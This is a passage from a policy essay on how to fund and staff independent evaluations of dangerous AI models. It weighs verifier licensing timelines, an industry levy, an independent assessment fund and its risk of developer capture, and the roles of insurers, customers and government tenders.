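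The bill's timetable for licensed verifiers is more cautious. The duty to use one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that has room for a client. This should avoid the worst of the shortage that the EU had with device certifiers, but the duty could still begin before there are enough verifiers. If the first verifier had room for one client and five developers needed a verifier, four of them would need other verifiers to get licences within the year. The bill could instead extend the duty to one more developer each time verifiers added enough staff to take another client, starting with the developers whose models pose the greatest danger.

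The same provision makes it easy for a reluctant government to prevent verification. The Under Secretary has to write the licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. An official who found every applicant too close to the AI industry could postpone the duty indefinitely. The SEC used similar freedom to avoid assigning credit rating agencies. It would help to set a date after which government staff would carry out the assessments if nobody had a licence.

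Two other provisions should help with the supply of verifiers. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, so a firm that understands company management could hire a biology team for one part of an assessment. No verifier would need to employ every kind of specialist, though several might then depend on the same subcontractor. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, probably before the duty to use a verifier began, which would give Congress time to pay for training or change the start date.

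### What a small levy would raise

A levy could pay for evaluation without letting any developer choose who gets the money. If the developers covered by a law had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. That is more than seven times what METR received in contributions in 2024, and well above the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in six months of 2026. At $300,000 per person, the levy would pay for 333 evaluators, which may be about as many specialists as the field now has.

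The field couldn't absorb the levy's $100 million in the first year. Suppose it has 300 specialists, whose existing funding continues, and can add only 60 more in a year. The new specialists' salaries and overheads would use $18 million. If the fund had to spend the remaining $82 million on the same 360 people, that would be about $228,000 extra for each. Higher pay would stop some from leaving for developers and eventually attract others, so the money wouldn't all be wasted. But the fund would get better value if it could save money for later years and spend more on training and back-checks at the start.

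The federal bill already contains most of the legal provisions a levy would need. It would require large developers to register each year and pay a fee, although the fee could cover only the cost of the register. The Illinois law also requires large developers to file statements and pay fees. A legislature could raise such a fee and use the money to pay evaluators, much as levies on listed companies and brokers pay for inspections of American auditors.

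A levy on total revenue would charge Google for its advertising sales, while a levy on AI revenue would give companies a reason to record that revenue elsewhere. The AI Assessment Fund proposal described by Tech Policy Press would instead base the levy on capital spending on general-purpose AI. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of that spending, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. Six companies would together provide $60 million to $300 million a year.

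A charge based on capital spending also has a gap, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending. The federal bill's definition of AI development spending would close the gap, because it counts everything a company pays for training, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer that barely qualified as very large would owe about $1.7 million a year. One that barely qualified as large would owe about $170,000, less than the $210,000 that a single evaluation cost in the earlier example. The largest companies would therefore pay for part of the smaller ones' evaluations. That is reasonable if the aim is to test every dangerous model, but the largest companies will probably object.

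### Can developers capture the fund?

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, in which an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the evaluators, set their required qualifications and approve a list of methods. Gujarat's trial also used a central pool, though the researchers raised the money for it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money. They also propose rotating evaluators after a set period with one company and creating a protected channel for reporting interference.

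The main objection is that the companies could control the fund. If contributions are voluntary, a company can threaten to stop paying when it dislikes an evaluator. Suppose one company contributes $50 million and five others contribute $10 million each. The largest then provides half of the fund's income, far more than the 10% or 15% from one client that would worry an auditor. Although evaluators would depend less on each developer, the fund would depend heavily on the largest one. The Frontier Model Forum represents the developers, so they could influence the fund from the start.

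The fund's rules can take away most of this power. A compulsory levy is the most reliable solution, because no company can leave. Without one, companies could commit their money for five years at a time, and the fund could keep a reserve big enough to survive losing its largest contributor. The proposal gives industry a role alongside civil society in running the fund, but it would be safer to let companies comment on methods and security without giving them a vote on who evaluates whom. An independent administrator also makes it easier to show that rival companies aren't using the fund to coordinate in breach of competition law.

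Somebody also has to check the evaluators that the fund chooses. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American company auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality. Spending a fifth of a $100 million annual levy, or $20 million a year, on such checks would probably achieve more than spending it on more first-time evaluations, because there is now little evidence about which evaluators are accurate.

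The fund would also need access to models, which money alone can't secure. A voluntary fund could make access a condition of membership, but a developer could still delay or restrict it. The federal bill would give verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, so a levy would work best alongside such a law.

### Insurers and customers

Koivula and Tlaie begin with the origin of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. The founders had good reason to want honest inspections, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own property.

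An insurer also has a reason to pay for evaluations, but only to reduce losses it covers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays up to $500 million. An evaluation that halved the chance would be worth $25 million a year to society. It would save the insurer only $250,000 a year, which is the most the insurer would pay for it. Insurers would therefore pay too little for tests of the most serious dangers, though they would readily pay for tests that prevent frequent, moderate losses from things like faulty code or bad advice.

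Supporters of insurance reply that governments can increase what insurers have to pay. If the law made developers liable for the damage and required cover of $5 billion, the same evaluation would save the insurer $2.5 million. Koivula and Tlaie consider strong liability laws necessary for this reason, but acknowledge that worldwide AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, because nobody knows what an insurer will pay for until they do. Even with these changes, no policy would cover the worst disasters in full. Insurers could pay for some of the evaluation work and a levy for the rest.

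Customers have the opposite problem, because there are too many of them. If a $210,000 evaluation would save 1,000 businesses $1,000 each a year, it would be worth $1 million a year to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Customers also care mostly about failures that hurt their own business. A bank wants to know whether a model makes mistakes with accounts, but has little reason to pay to test whether the model could help a terrorist.

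A very large customer, such as a government, can overcome the first difficulty. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for sensitive uses such as health and defence. The requirement would apply only to developers that want government contracts, and those developers could choose lenient auditors. To prevent this, the government should name the auditor or pay it directly, and add the cost to the price it negotiates for the system. Other customers would also benefit if the contract required publication of the audit results.

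### Governments as buyers

A government is the natural buyer for tests of dangers that mostly threaten outsiders. It can employ evaluators itself or hire them through a public tender, in which organisations bid for a contract. A tender suits work that several organisations can do. It takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, and the published terms would be the market's first public prices.

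Critics doubt that governments have the skill to choose evaluators. An agency without experts can't judge whether a bid proposes a good test, so it may choose the cheapest. Factory audits in Gujarat became so cheap that many auditors couldn't afford to do them properly. A government can avoid this by fixing a realistic price and letting bidders compete on the quality of their staff and methods. It would still need a few experts to compare the bids and read the reports. At the earlier rate, five to ten specialists would cost $1.5 million to $3 million a year, far less than a complete public evaluation service.

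The government could use a tender to buy evaluators' time rather than finished reports. It could invite bids for two-year retainers, each for a team with a stated number of working days, and order tests as new models appear. For the most important dangers, it could hire at least two organisations and have one check a sample of another's work.

A government may lack the will to have AI models tested properly, which is harder to fix than a lack of skill. It may want its own country's developers to beat foreign rivals, cut the budget after an election, or rely on the models it is supposed to have tested. Private buyers have conflicts of interest too, so the better response is to protect public funding rather than leave evaluation to developers. A levy could, for instance, go straight into a fund with a fixed legal purpose, which would keep the money out of yearly budget decisions. Evaluators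 should also have the right to publish their findings, so that the public can see when a government ignores a warning.
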